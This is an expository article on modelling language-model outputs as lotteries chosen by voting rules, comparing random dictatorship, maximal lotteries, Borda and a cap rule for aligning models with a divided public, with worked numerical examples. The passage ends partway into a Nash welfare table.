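# Language models as lotteries: probabilistic social choice and whether AI answers should mirror a divided public

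## How a language model's output resembles a lottery chosen by voters

A large language model generates text by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next word and drawing one at random. Asked the same question a hundred times, it may take one position sixty times and the opposite position forty times. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision, has long dealt with such distributions, because some voting rules produce a lottery over the candidates instead of a winner. In recent years, researchers have connected the two subjects by treating the training of language models on human judgments as a sort of election whose result is a lottery over answers.

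The comparison is useful because people disagree about many of the things they ask chatbots. If 60 percent of a population holds one view and 40 percent holds the opposite, a developer could build a model that always gives the majority's view, one that gives each view in proportion to its support, or one that lays out both views every time. The choice depends partly on moral judgment and partly on what voting rules can achieve and how training changes a model's probabilities.

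### From word probabilities to whole responses

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token, as if rolling a weighted die, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one. It stops when it draws an end marker.

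The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. In the textbook's example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Calculating this product for every possible response gives a distribution over complete responses for each prompt. Researchers call this distribution the model's policy. A user who types the prompt sees one response drawn from it.

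The conversion also works in reverse. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) proves that step-by-step choices can exactly reproduce any lottery over a finite set of complete texts. At each step, the probability of a continuation is its share of the total probability of the texts that are still possible. Suppose the target lottery is "dark red" with probability 0.3, "dark blue" with 0.2 and "green" with 0.5. The model should open with "dark" half the time and then follow it with "red" with probability 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, which gives "dark red" a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't stop a model from following whatever lottery a voting rule selects. If a model fails to follow it, the cause is the model's training or the settings used to run it.

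Temperature is the setting that matters most here. The program divides every score by the temperature before converting scores into probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and then rescaling so they sum to 1. Suppose a question has two one-token answers, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.16, or about 69 percent and 31 percent after rescaling.

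| Temperature | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 (no change) | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The sampling formula divides by the temperature, so the temperature can't actually be zero, and "temperature 0" is shorthand for always taking the most likely token. Jurafsky and Martin explain that operators rarely do this because the text comes out generic and repetitive. Sampling from the unchanged distribution produces a strange sentence now and then, because the many rare tokens together have enough probability that one is occasionally chosen. A common compromise is to lower the temperature somewhat. Operators do this to make the prose readable, but it also removes some minority answers.

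Customers can't adjust the temperature of several current commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature and related sampling controls out of their requests. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove both temperature and requests for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before it answers, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Customers can still shift the odds by rewording the prompt. But the company decides how strongly the lottery favors the most likely answers, and outsiders who want to know the odds have to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

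### Strings and answers

A policy is a probability distribution over strings of text, but people disagree about answers, and one answer can be worded in many ways. "Yes," "I'd support that" and a three-paragraph case in favor may all express the same position. An answer's share is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the sum also covers every chain of reasoning that could lead to the answer.

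*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) treats two strings as equivalent if they express the same answer to the question, so the model's distribution over strings induces a distribution over classes of answers. Since no one can list all the strings, the method is to draw many responses and sort them by meaning. Some responses will fit none of the classes a researcher had in mind, and *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) keeps a separate entry for their probability. This entry could be large on a contested political question, because it would include refusals and changes of subject. The same paper distinguishes the probability of an answer from a probability that the model prints as text. A model may write "about 60 percent of people favor this" without favoring the proposal in 60 percent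 of its responses, and the reverse is also possible.

Grouping outputs by meaning can change the ranking of the answers. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that wordings such as "computer" and "PC" split the probability of one concept between them, so the most likely string may not express the most likely answer. Lowering the temperature makes this worse because it favors the most likely wording, even when that wording belongs to a minority answer. Suppose one answer has a 60 percent share spread evenly over six one-token wordings, at 0.1 each, and its rival has a single one-token wording at 0.4. At temperature 0.5 the rival's share rises to 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73 percent, and at temperature 0 the model gives the rival answer every time.

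### Profiles, voting rules and a small electorate

In voting theory, the options are called alternatives. Each voter ranks them, and the list of everyone's rankings is the profile. For a large population, it is easier to record the fraction of people who hold each ranking, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the profile this way. A social choice function takes a profile and returns a winner, while a probabilistic social choice function returns a lottery, meaning a probability for each alternative. Some papers, including *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025), call this probabilistic function a social decision scheme.

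Probabilistic voting rules include ordinary ones. As *Nash without Numbers* (2026) notes, any rule that names winners becomes a lottery rule once all the probability goes to those winners. The policy of a model that always gives the same answer is therefore also a lottery, with all the probability on that answer. Other rules spread the probability more widely. Random dictatorship adopts the first choice of a randomly drawn voter, and the rule of maximal lotteries picks a lottery that no other lottery beats in head-to-head votes on average.

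In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the example of five voters choosing a favorite color.

| | Two voters | Three voters |
|---|---|---|
| First | red | blue |
| Second | green | red |
| Third | blue | green |

We can summarize this profile by its first-choice shares, which are 60 percent for blue, 40 percent for red and zero for green. We can also use pairwise shares, the fraction of voters who prefer one color to another when only those two are on offer. Blue has 60 percent against each of the other colors, and red has 100 percent against green. First-choice shares omit everything below the top of each ballot, while pairwise shares don't show which combinations of preferences individual voters hold. Different rules use different summaries, and they prescribe different results for these five people.

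### Training as an election

Developers first train a chatbot to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then to follow instructions by imitating good examples, and finally to produce responses that people like. The last stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators recruited by the developer see a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the better one. The developer uses these judgments to fit a second model, the reward model, which scores any response, including those no annotator saw. Further training shifts the language model toward responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying far from its starting distribution. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared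 judgment. When annotators really disagree, fitting one score for everybody settles the conflict in a particular way, even if nobody chose that way on purpose.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues formally set out the correspondence between language models and voting theory. They built on several earlier papers that treated alignment, the work of making a model behave as people want, as a problem of social choice.

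| In an election | In a language model |
|---|---|
| The question on the ballot | The prompt |
| The alternatives | All possible responses up to some maximum length |
| The voters | The annotators |
| The profile | The annotators' preferences, visible only through their comparisons |
| The voting rule | The training procedure |
| The lottery | The trained policy for that prompt |
| The draw | The response one user receives |

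They describe the trained model as the probabilistic social choice function. It seems cleaner to give that role to the training procedure, since a finished model no longer takes in ballots. The policy is then the lottery the procedure returns. Either way, they divide alignment into choosing a lottery rule with good properties and training the model until its policy comes close to the lottery the rule prescribes.

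The analogy is loose in a few places. A ballot has a handful of names, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 strings of only twenty tokens. Capping the length makes the set of alternatives finite, as the theorems require, but the set is still unmanageably large. Many of the alternatives are also near-copies of each other. Halpern and colleagues warn that some voting rules produce a different result when near-copies of a candidate join the race, which is rare in politics but routine when a model generates the candidates.

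The annotators, who act as the voters, also compare only a few pairs of responses instead of ranking them all. Ten alternatives allow more than 3.6 million rankings, and Kim and colleagues say that collecting full rankings over a large set is too expensive to be practical. The reward model has to infer the rest, and Halpern and colleagues list three ways it must generalize: from the responses that annotators judged to new ones, from the training prompts to new prompts, and from the annotators to the wider population of users. This is probably the weakest point of the comparison, because a model's lottery on most prompts is extrapolated from judgments about other prompts, whereas an election result follows directly from the ballots. The annotators may not resemble the public either, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that developers need a representative sample for the method to be fair.

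A town that picks its mayor by lottery draws once, but a chatbot draws again for every user, so its probabilities become frequencies. If a million people put the same question to a model that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, about 600,000 of them receive the first answer, and chance will seldom move that figure by more than a thousand. Each person sees only one answer, but the public as a whole receives a mix very close to the lottery's probabilities. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) relies on the same fact in a related setting, where a developer sends each request at random to one of several versions of a model. The overall refusal rate is then the average of the versions' refusal rates, weighted by the probability of sending a request to each.

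### Two meanings of pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) supplied the vocabulary that researchers now use for models that reflect disagreement. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a reference population if it is as likely as that population to give each response to a prompt. Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable. A response is Overton pluralistic if it covers every reasonable answer to the question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The paper also defines steerable pluralism, a model's ability to take on a perspective that someone specifies.

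*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of a city considering more car-free streets. In an invented population, 50 percent want a broad expansion, 30 percent want an expansion with exemptions and 20 percent want no change. An Overton-pluralistic model describes all three positions to everyone who asks. A distributionally pluralistic model argues for a broad expansion in 50 percent of its responses, for an expansion with exemptions in 30 percent and for no change in 20 percent.

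Only distributional pluralism requires the lottery to spread probability over more than one response. A model can put all its probability on one well-made overview of the debate and fully satisfy the Overton definition. Mode collapse, the concentration of a model's probability on one or a few responses, therefore prevents distributional pluralism on a divided question but may not harm Overton pluralism. An overview is also a separate alternative, which annotators can rank above or below any one-sided answer.

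Distributional pluralism concerns what people would say if asked, whereas a profile in the training election records which responses they want from the model. Someone who favors car-free streets may still want a chatbot to stay neutral about them, and would then count toward the 50 percent in a survey but toward the overview in a vote. Mirroring, in the sense of giving each answer a probability equal to the share of people who hold it, uses the survey results, while random dictatorship uses the votes. The two give the same probabilities only if people want a model to say what they would say themselves.

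Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism crucial for models that stand in for a population, for instance to try out a questionnaire before real people see it. For a general assistant such as ChatGPT, they ask who the target population would be and leave the question open. The choice of population matters because a model can match the population as a whole while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size that choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model that swaps these probabilities. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and it runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no overlap. For the whole population the distance is 0, since both the people and the model split evenly, but within each group it is 0.6.

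## Theorems about voting rules that return lotteries

The five voters from the color example show how far lottery rules can disagree. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green.

The Borda rule gives a color one point each time a voter ranks it above another color. Red gets two points from each of its two supporters and one from each of the other three voters, for a total of 7. Blue gets 6 and green gets 2, so red wins. (RLHF with no penalty for leaving the starting distribution also favors the answer with the highest Borda score.) Maximal lotteries pick blue with certainty, because three of the five voters prefer blue to each of the other colors. Random dictatorship chooses each color with probability equal to its share of first choices, which is 60 percent for blue and 40 percent for red.

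| Rule | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Borda score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Red wins under Borda only when green is on the ballot, even though all five voters rank green below red. Without green, blue wins by 3 points to 2. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this against Borda. The other two rules give the same result with or without green.

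### Random dictatorship and honest voting

Under random dictatorship, no voter can gain by lying. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins, so a voter does best to rank their true favorite first. The order of the other names makes no difference.

In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that any strategyproof and efficient rule must be a random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed chance of being selected and the selected voter's top choice wins. His theorem covers elections with at least three alternatives in which voters submit strict rankings and every combination of rankings can occur. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever utilities underlie their true ranking and however the others vote. It is efficient if it never selects an alternative when every voter prefers the same other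 alternative. If the rule also treats all voters alike, they all have the same chance of being selected.

With only two alternatives the theorem fails, since a majority vote is efficient and gives nobody a reason to lie. It also fails without the efficiency condition. Sprumont (2025), in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, discusses a proportional Borda rule, which gives each alternative a probability equal to its share of the Borda points. For the five voters, red would win with probability 7/15, blue with 6/15 and green with 2/15. Each ballot adds a fixed amount of probability to its first choice, half as much to its second and nothing to its third, so a lie can only move probability toward colors the voter likes less. The rule is therefore strategyproof, but it is not efficient, because green can win even though everyone prefers red.

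The condition that every ranking can occur also matters. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study preferences restricted to what they call linear utilities. A fixed list of features describes each response, and a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its features. In this setting, other rules besides random dictatorship are strategyproof, including rules that settle each choice between two responses by a separate vote.

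Random dictatorship can also be derived without considering whether voters lie. As Sprumont explains, Andrew McLennan showed in 1980 that two requirements essentially characterize it. The rule must follow the voters when they all agree, and when only two alternatives are available, the odds between them must depend only on how voters rank those two.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a pretrained language model, which has learned only to predict text, already behaves somewhat like a random dictatorship. The voters are the people who wrote the training text, and each counts in proportion to how much they wrote. The resemblance is loose, because what someone writes about a question may not be the answer they would want a chatbot to give, and people who never write have no vote. A random dictatorship's protection against lying also disappears. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that voters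 do best by being honest only if their chance of selection doesn't depend on what they submit, whereas anyone can increase their weight in a training set by posting more.

### The welfare cost of drawing one voter

A rule that uses only first choices can miss an answer that everybody ranks a close second. Economists and computer scientists measure such losses by the rule's distortion. For any electorate, they divide the total utility that the best single alternative would give the voters by the expected total utility under the rule. The distortion is the largest value this ratio can reach over all possible electorates. If it is 3, the rule's expected total utility is always at least a third of what the best alternative would give.

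Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, calculate distortion for large electorates whose ballots are noisy. Each voter has a utility between 0 and 1 for each of *m* alternatives, and ranks X above Y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(u_X − u_Y))), where a larger *s* means that ballots follow utilities more closely. The distortion of random dictatorship is at least (1 − ε)*m* for any fixed ε above zero, and at most *m*·e^*s*. For maximal lotteries they cite an earlier result of (*s*/2)·(1 + e^(−*s*))/(1 − e^(−*s*)). At *s* = 4 this is about 2.1 for any number of answers, while random dictatorship's worst case with a hundred answers is at least about 100.

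The gap can arise without real disagreement. Suppose there are ten answers, everyone gets a utility of 0.01 from the same one and nothing from the rest, and *s* is 1. This preference is so weak relative to the noise that the good answer is first on only 10.1 percent of ballots, and random dictatorship delivers about a tenth of the achievable welfare. But the good answer wins every head-to-head vote with 50.25 percent, and in a large electorate that margin is enough for a maximal lottery to choose it every time. Some of the measured welfare loss under random dictatorship therefore comes from treating noisy first choices as accurate.

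A result from Wojtowicz and colleagues looks even worse for random dictatorship, whose distortion has no upper limit when utilities are linear. This happens because the rule ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 99 people each gain 1 unit from answer A and lose 1 from answer B, while one person loses 200 from A and gains 200 from B. The total is −101 for A and 101 for B. Random dictatorship gives A 99 percent of the time, for an expected total of about −99, which is worse than flipping a coin. A majority vote does slightly worse, at −101, because it always gives A, so the problem here comes more from ballots that ignore intensity than from drawing voters at random. The researchers also fitted preferences to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. They did not find this pattern in any of the four, and random dictatorship lost only a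 limited part of the best achievable welfare. Even so, it left some of the 2,387 people who judged chatbot responses worse off than random choice would have, as did RLHF and the policy that maximized total welfare.

A literal random dictatorship over users would require a separate model for each person and a random draw for every request. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, with linear utilities, a single model can have the same expected effect. Their model, like each person, has a weight for each feature of a response, and its odds of choosing one response over another depend on the weighted difference between them. Its effect on people depends only on one number per feature, which is how much of that feature the model's choices deliver on average compared with a coin flip. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that person's own weight for the feature.

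A random dictatorship also has such a list, which is the average of the lists for everyone's ideal models. Every list inside the achievable range corresponds to exactly one choice of model weights (leaving aside weights that never affect a choice). So if the random dictatorship's list is inside the range, exactly one model has the same list, and it gives each person the same expected welfare as the random dictatorship does. If the list is on the edge of the range, as it is when everyone agrees, a single model can only approach it.

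This result is weaker than mirroring, because the match holds on average over prompts and can fail on every individual prompt. Suppose responses vary in only one feature, which 60 percent of people like and 40 percent dislike. On one prompt the two responses differ in that feature by 1, and on a second, equally common prompt they differ by 2. Random dictatorship gives the majority's preferred response 60 percent of the time on both prompts. The matching model gives it about 56 percent of the time on the first and 62 percent on the second.

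### Maximal lotteries and the margin game

Maximal lotteries come from a game. Two players each name an answer without seeing the other's choice, and the payoff to a player is the fraction of voters who prefer that player's answer minus the fraction who prefer the opponent's. This difference is the pairwise margin. Both players may randomize. The game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither can have an advantage, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some lottery never loses on average. If *M*(i, j) is the margin of answer i over answer j, a lottery *p* is maximal when

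Σ p(i) · M(i, j) · q(j) ≥ 0 for every lottery q,

with the sum running over all pairs of answers. In other words, if we draw one answer from *p*, another from any rival lottery, and a voter at random, the voter will prefer the answer from *p* at least half the time, counting ties as half.

An answer that beats every other answer head to head is called a Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. The lottery gives a Condorcet winner all the probability, as it did with blue. It divides the probability among several answers only when there is no Condorcet winner, usually because majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose that of ten voters, four rank *abc* (a first, then b, then c), three rank *bca*, two rank *cab* and one ranks *cba*.

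| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 6 to 4 | a by 2 |
| b against c | 7 to 3 | b by 4 |
| c against a | 6 to 4 | c by 2 |

Each answer beats one rival and loses to the other. The maximal lottery has to break even against an opponent who always names the same answer. Against a, that requires 2p(c) − 2p(b) = 0, so b and c have equal probabilities. Against b, it requires 2p(a) − 4p(c) = 0, so a has twice the probability of c. The lottery therefore gives 1/2 to a and 1/4 each to b and c. The first-choice shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and b has the highest Borda score, with 11 points to 10 for a and 9 for c.

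So a maximal lottery doesn't mirror opinion even when it randomizes. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two, so an answer can become less likely to be chosen when it gains support. Suppose the voter with the ballot *cba* moves *a* above *b*, changing the ballot to *cab*. The margin of *a* over *b* grows from 2 to 4, and the probability of *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The new lottery gives *b* a probability of 0.2 and *c* a probability of 0.4.

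The case for the rule rests largely on two theorems. Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved in 2016 that, given technical conditions such as continuity, only maximal lotteries satisfy two kinds of consistency. Population consistency requires that if two separate electorates would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. Composition consistency applies when a group of similar answers, such as several wordings of one position, appear next to each other on every ballot. The rule must give the group the probability that a single answer in its place would get, and divide that probability as if all the voters were voting only on the answers in the group. No rule that names winners instead of returning a lottery can satisfy both.

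Random dictatorship satisfies population consistency but not composition consistency. Suppose 60 percent of voters rank two wordings of one position at the top, with the plain wording first, and the other 40 percent rank both at the bottom, with the ornate wording ahead of the plain one. In a vote on the two wordings alone, random dictatorship would choose the plain wording with 60 percent probability and the ornate one with 40 percent. In the full vote, it never chooses the ornate wording, because nobody ranks it first.

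Brandl and Brandt published the other theorem in 2020. It revisits Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a collective ranking can respect unanimous preferences, compare any two alternatives using only the voters' views of those two, and avoid making one voter a dictator. Brandl and Brandt instead considered individual and collective preferences over lotteries, and did not require these preferences to be transitive. Under conditions that Maura-Rivero and colleagues summarize as continuity, convexity and symmetry, plus some technical ones, exactly one method satisfies Arrow's demands while treating all voters alike, and it places the maximal lottery first.

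Maura-Rivero and colleagues rely heavily on this theorem in recommending maximal lotteries for language models, but its assumptions are demanding. Voters must prefer whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better result when we draw one alternative from each. Someone who ranks a over b over c would then choose a 60 percent chance of a and a 40 percent chance of c over a guarantee of b, however bad c is. Few people would reason that way about a medical or legal question.

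The Smith set is the smallest group of answers whose members each beat every answer outside it in a head-to-head vote, and it always exists. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use this fact to answer the objection that one string of text seems unlikely to beat all the others. They consider any response from the Smith set adequate. For example, a majority may prefer each of several good summaries of the French Revolution to everything outside that group, even if no single summary defeats all the others.

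Since maximal lotteries are efficient and differ from random dictatorship, Gibbard's theorem implies that voters can sometimes benefit from lying. Kim and colleagues give an example that works with 24 voters. Ten rank x first, six rank y first and eight rank z first, and each group splits evenly over the order of the other two. Then x beats y by 14 to 10 and z by 13 to 11, so the maximal lottery selects x with certainty. If the four z supporters who rank x second report ranking it last, y beats x by 14 to 10, which creates a cycle. In the new maximal lottery, z's probability rises from zero to 50 percent, and x and y get 25 percent each.

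A small change in the mix of annotators can also change the result a great deal. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to compare whole models instead of single answers, and gives an example with two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by a margin of 0.6. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, again by 0.6, which makes a cycle. If English speakers are 51 percent of the pool, model 1 beats both rivals and gets all the probability. If they are 49 percent, the pooled votes form a cycle, and the lottery gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5 percent each and model 2 the remaining 1 percent.

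The same researchers found a milder version of the problem in votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' responses. The maximal lottery over a set of models, most of them from 2025, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a probability of 100 percent, although that model did noticeably worse with speakers of some languages. The researchers propose judging each lottery by its result in the group it serves worst, and choosing the lottery for which that result is best. With four language groups, this robust lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.3 percent, DeepSeek R1 29.7 percent, Llama 4 Maverick 27.4 percent and Opus 4 6.7 percent.

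### Why a rule can't satisfy both the majority and every group

Random dictatorship gives each answer a probability equal to its first-choice share, and maximal lotteries always elect a Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues ask whether a rule could achieve a weaker form of proportionality and still elect Condorcet winners. Their axiom of population-proportional alignment requires each answer's probability to be at least some positive fraction of its first-choice share. The fraction can be tiny and can differ between electorates.

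A rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists cannot satisfy even this axiom. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer answer B. A is the Condorcet winner, so the rule must give A probability 1 and B probability 0. But the axiom requires B's probability to be a positive fraction of 40 percent, which zero is not. The same conflict arises with any number of answers whenever a Condorcet winner exists and some voter's favorite is a different answer.

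More data or better training can't remove this conflict, since it arises even with two answers and perfect knowledge of what everyone wants. A developer has to decide which property matters more on a given question. Rules that elect Condorcet winners are also fragile near a tie, because an answer's probability drops from 1 to 0 when its support falls from 51 to 49 percent. But random dictatorship never selects a Condorcet winner that is nobody's first choice, even though that answer would beat every other in a head-to-head vote.

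### What head-to-head votes leave out

Proportionality also faces a practical obstacle. A developer can estimate pairwise shares from annotators' pooled comparisons, but even perfect pairwise shares don't determine first-choice shares.

Suppose half of a population ranks *abc* and the other half ranks *cba*. Each ranking is the reverse of the other, so every head-to-head vote is a tie. The same is true of a second population in which half ranks *bac* and half ranks *cab*. The first population's favorites are split equally between *a* and *c*, and the second's between *b* and *c*. Random dictatorship should therefore respond differently to the two populations, but a method that uses only pairwise shares must treat them identically.

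The problem also arises without ties. Kim and colleagues describe a population divided equally among the rankings *abc*, *bac* and *cab*, and another in which two thirds rank *abc* and one third ranks *cba*. In both, two thirds of people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer a to c and two thirds prefer b to c. But in the first population each alternative is the first choice of one third of people, while in the second two thirds put a first and one third put c first. Sprumont shows that this ambiguity is normal with three alternatives. The pairwise shares determine the first-choice shares only if the pairwise shares lie on the boundary of what a population of consistent voters could produce.

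Sprumont also finds that the ambiguity disappears under certain restrictions on preferences. In his "sequentially binary" domains, we can build each voter's ranking from the bottom up through a series of two-way choices, starting with which of two given alternatives is the worst. For example, suppose there are three positions on a left-right scale, and everyone likes positions less the farther they lie from their own on either side. Then a person prefers the left position to the center only if the left is their favorite, and likewise for the right. The share of people who prefer left to center is therefore the share whose first choice is left, the same holds for right, and everyone else puts the center first. This works for three positions on one dimension, but many questions people ask a chatbot don't fit on a line.

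Developers could also collect different data. They could ask annotators for their favorite from a list, or record who made each comparison and reconstruct individual rankings. The impossibility applies to pooled comparisons, which standard preference training uses.

### Capping each answer at its worst result

An answer's pairwise shares limit its first-choice share but don't determine it. Anyone who ranks a first prefers a to every other answer, so a's first-choice share can't exceed the lowest of its pairwise shares.

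Kim and colleagues turn these caps into a voting rule. They find each answer's lowest pairwise share, then divide by the sum of all the caps so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the five voters, blue's cap is 0.6, red's is 0.4 (its share against blue) and green's is 0, because everyone prefers red to green. The caps already sum to 1, and the rule reproduces random dictatorship exactly. It does so whenever there are only two answers. In the ten-voter cycle the results are a little off:

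| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice share | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Cap | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Probability under the cap rule | 36% | 36% | 27% |
| Probability in the maximal lottery | 50% | 25% | 25% |

If *S* is the sum of the caps, each answer's probability is its cap divided by *S*. An answer's cap is at least as large as its first-choice share, so its probability is at least that share divided by *S*. In the cycle, *S* is 1.1, so every answer gets at least about 91 percent of its share. A developer can compute *S*, and therefore the strength of this guarantee, from the pairwise data without knowing the true shares.

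Kim and colleagues prove that with *M* possible answers, no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee every answer a probability of more than 2/*M* times its share. An answer's share here is the fraction of people who rank it first. Suppose every head-to-head vote is a tie. Any lottery must give some answer a probability of at most 1/*M*. The ties could come from a population in which half the people rank that answer first and the other half rank it last. Its share is then 1/2, so its probability is at most 2/*M* times its share. With ten answers, a view held by half the population might appear in only a tenth of the responses.

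The cap rule does as well as this limit allows. The caps of any two answers sum to at most 1, because the fraction who prefer a to b and the fraction who prefer b to a sum to 1. So *M* caps sum to at most *M*/2, and the guarantee is at least 2/*M*.

Misreporting also has limited effects. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with first-choice share *w* can't raise its favorite's probability above (1 + *w*)/2 by lying, and the actual gain is often much smaller. Among the 24 voters, the lie that raised z from 0 to 50 percent in the maximal lottery raises it from 32.4 to 34.4 percent under the cap rule.

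| | Highest Borda score | Maximal lottery | Random dictatorship | Cap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra support never lowers an answer's probability | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Every answer gets a positive fraction of its first-choice share | no | no | yes | yes |
| A group's share limits what it can gain by lying | no | no | yes | yes |
| Always elects a Condorcet winner | no | yes | no | no |
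| Needs only pairwise shares | yes | yes | no | yes |

Kim and colleagues add an adjustable version for developers who want to favor majority winners somewhat. It multiplies each cap *u* by e^(*k·u*) before rescaling, so *k* = 0 gives the cap rule. With two answers at 60 and 40 percent, the majority answer's probability rises to 80 percent at *k* = 5 and 92 percent at *k* = 10. As *k* grows without limit, the probability of the answer with the highest cap approaches 100 percent. That answer is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

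For language models, the cap rule's most serious weakness is probably its treatment of near-copies. Suppose 60 percent of people hold one view, which has a single wording, and 40 percent hold another, which has ten wordings that people like equally well. The majority's answer has a cap of 0.6. Each of the ten wordings has a cap of 0.4, because 40 percent of people prefer it to the majority's answer and the wordings tie with one another. The caps sum to 4.6, and the ten wordings account for 4 of that, so the minority view gets 87 percent of the probability. Random dictatorship would give the minority view 40 percent in total. Anyone applying the cap rule to a language model would need to group responses by meaning first and then hold the vote between the groups.

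## Theorems about proportional representation in a lottery

Random dictatorship and the cap rule of Kim and colleagues measure a group's representation by how often its favorite answer appears. But people may care more about how good the answers are for them. The probabilities in a lottery that is proportional by that standard can differ considerably from the first-choice shares.

Suppose 60 percent of a population values answer *a* at 1 and answer *b* at 0, while the other 40 percent values *b* at 1 and *a* at 0. Everyone values a compromise, *c*, at 0.8. Random dictatorship never selects *c*, because nobody ranks it first. It gives the majority an expected value of 0.6 and the minority 0.4, whereas a model that always answers *c* gives both groups 0.8. Maximal lotteries and the Borda rule both select *a* every time, which gives the majority 1 and the minority 0.

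### The ex-ante core

Economists test whether a lottery treats groups in proportion by asking what each group could achieve alone. A group with 40 percent of the people may take 40 percent of the probability, spend it on any lottery it likes, and get nothing from the rest. If every member would do at least as well this way as under the actual lottery, and at least one would do better, the group has a complaint. A lottery is in the ex-ante core if no group has a complaint. In symbols, *p* is in the core if there is no group *S* and lottery *q* such that

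(|S|/n) · U_i(q) ≥ U_i(p) for every person i in S, with a strict inequality for at least one,

where *n* is the size of the population and U_i(*p*) is person i's expected value under *p*. "Ex ante" means that people judge the lottery before the draw.

Always answering *a* fails the test because the minority could put its 40 percent of the probability on *b* and get 0.4 instead of 0. Random dictatorship fails because the whole population could switch to *c* and give everyone 0.8. Always answering *c* passes because the majority alone could secure only 0.6 and the minority alone only 0.4, and no lottery gives one group more than 0.8 without giving the other less.

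### Nash welfare

We can find a lottery in the core by maximizing the product of everyone's expected values, which economists call Nash welfare. With a 60% majority and a 40% minority, each group's expected value is raised to the power of its population share, so the product is U_majority^0.6 × U_minority^0.4. The product is zero if either group gets nothing. Multiplying one person's values by a constant doesn't change which lottery maximizes the product, so nobody gains influence by reporting values on a larger scale.

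If the lottery *p* maximizes the product, moving a little probability toward another lottery *q* can't raise it. Taking the derivative of the product's logarithm turns this into the condition that, for every *q*, the population average of U_i(*q*)/U_i(*p*) is at most 1. We only need to check this for lotteries that always give one answer. Let *v* be the value of the compromise.

- If the model always answers *c*, the average ratio is 0.6/*v* for *a* and 0.4/*v* for *b*. Both are at most 1 when *v* is 0.6 or more.
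- If the model gives *a* 60 percent of the time and *b* 40 percent, the average ratio for *c* is 0.6 × *v*/0.6 + 0.4 × *v*/0.4, or 2*v*. This is at most 1 when *v* is 0.5 or less.
- Between 0.5 and 0.6, the best lottery gives *c* a probability of 0.4/(1 − *v*) and *a* the rest.

| Value of *c* | *a* | *b* | *c* | Majority's value | Minority's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
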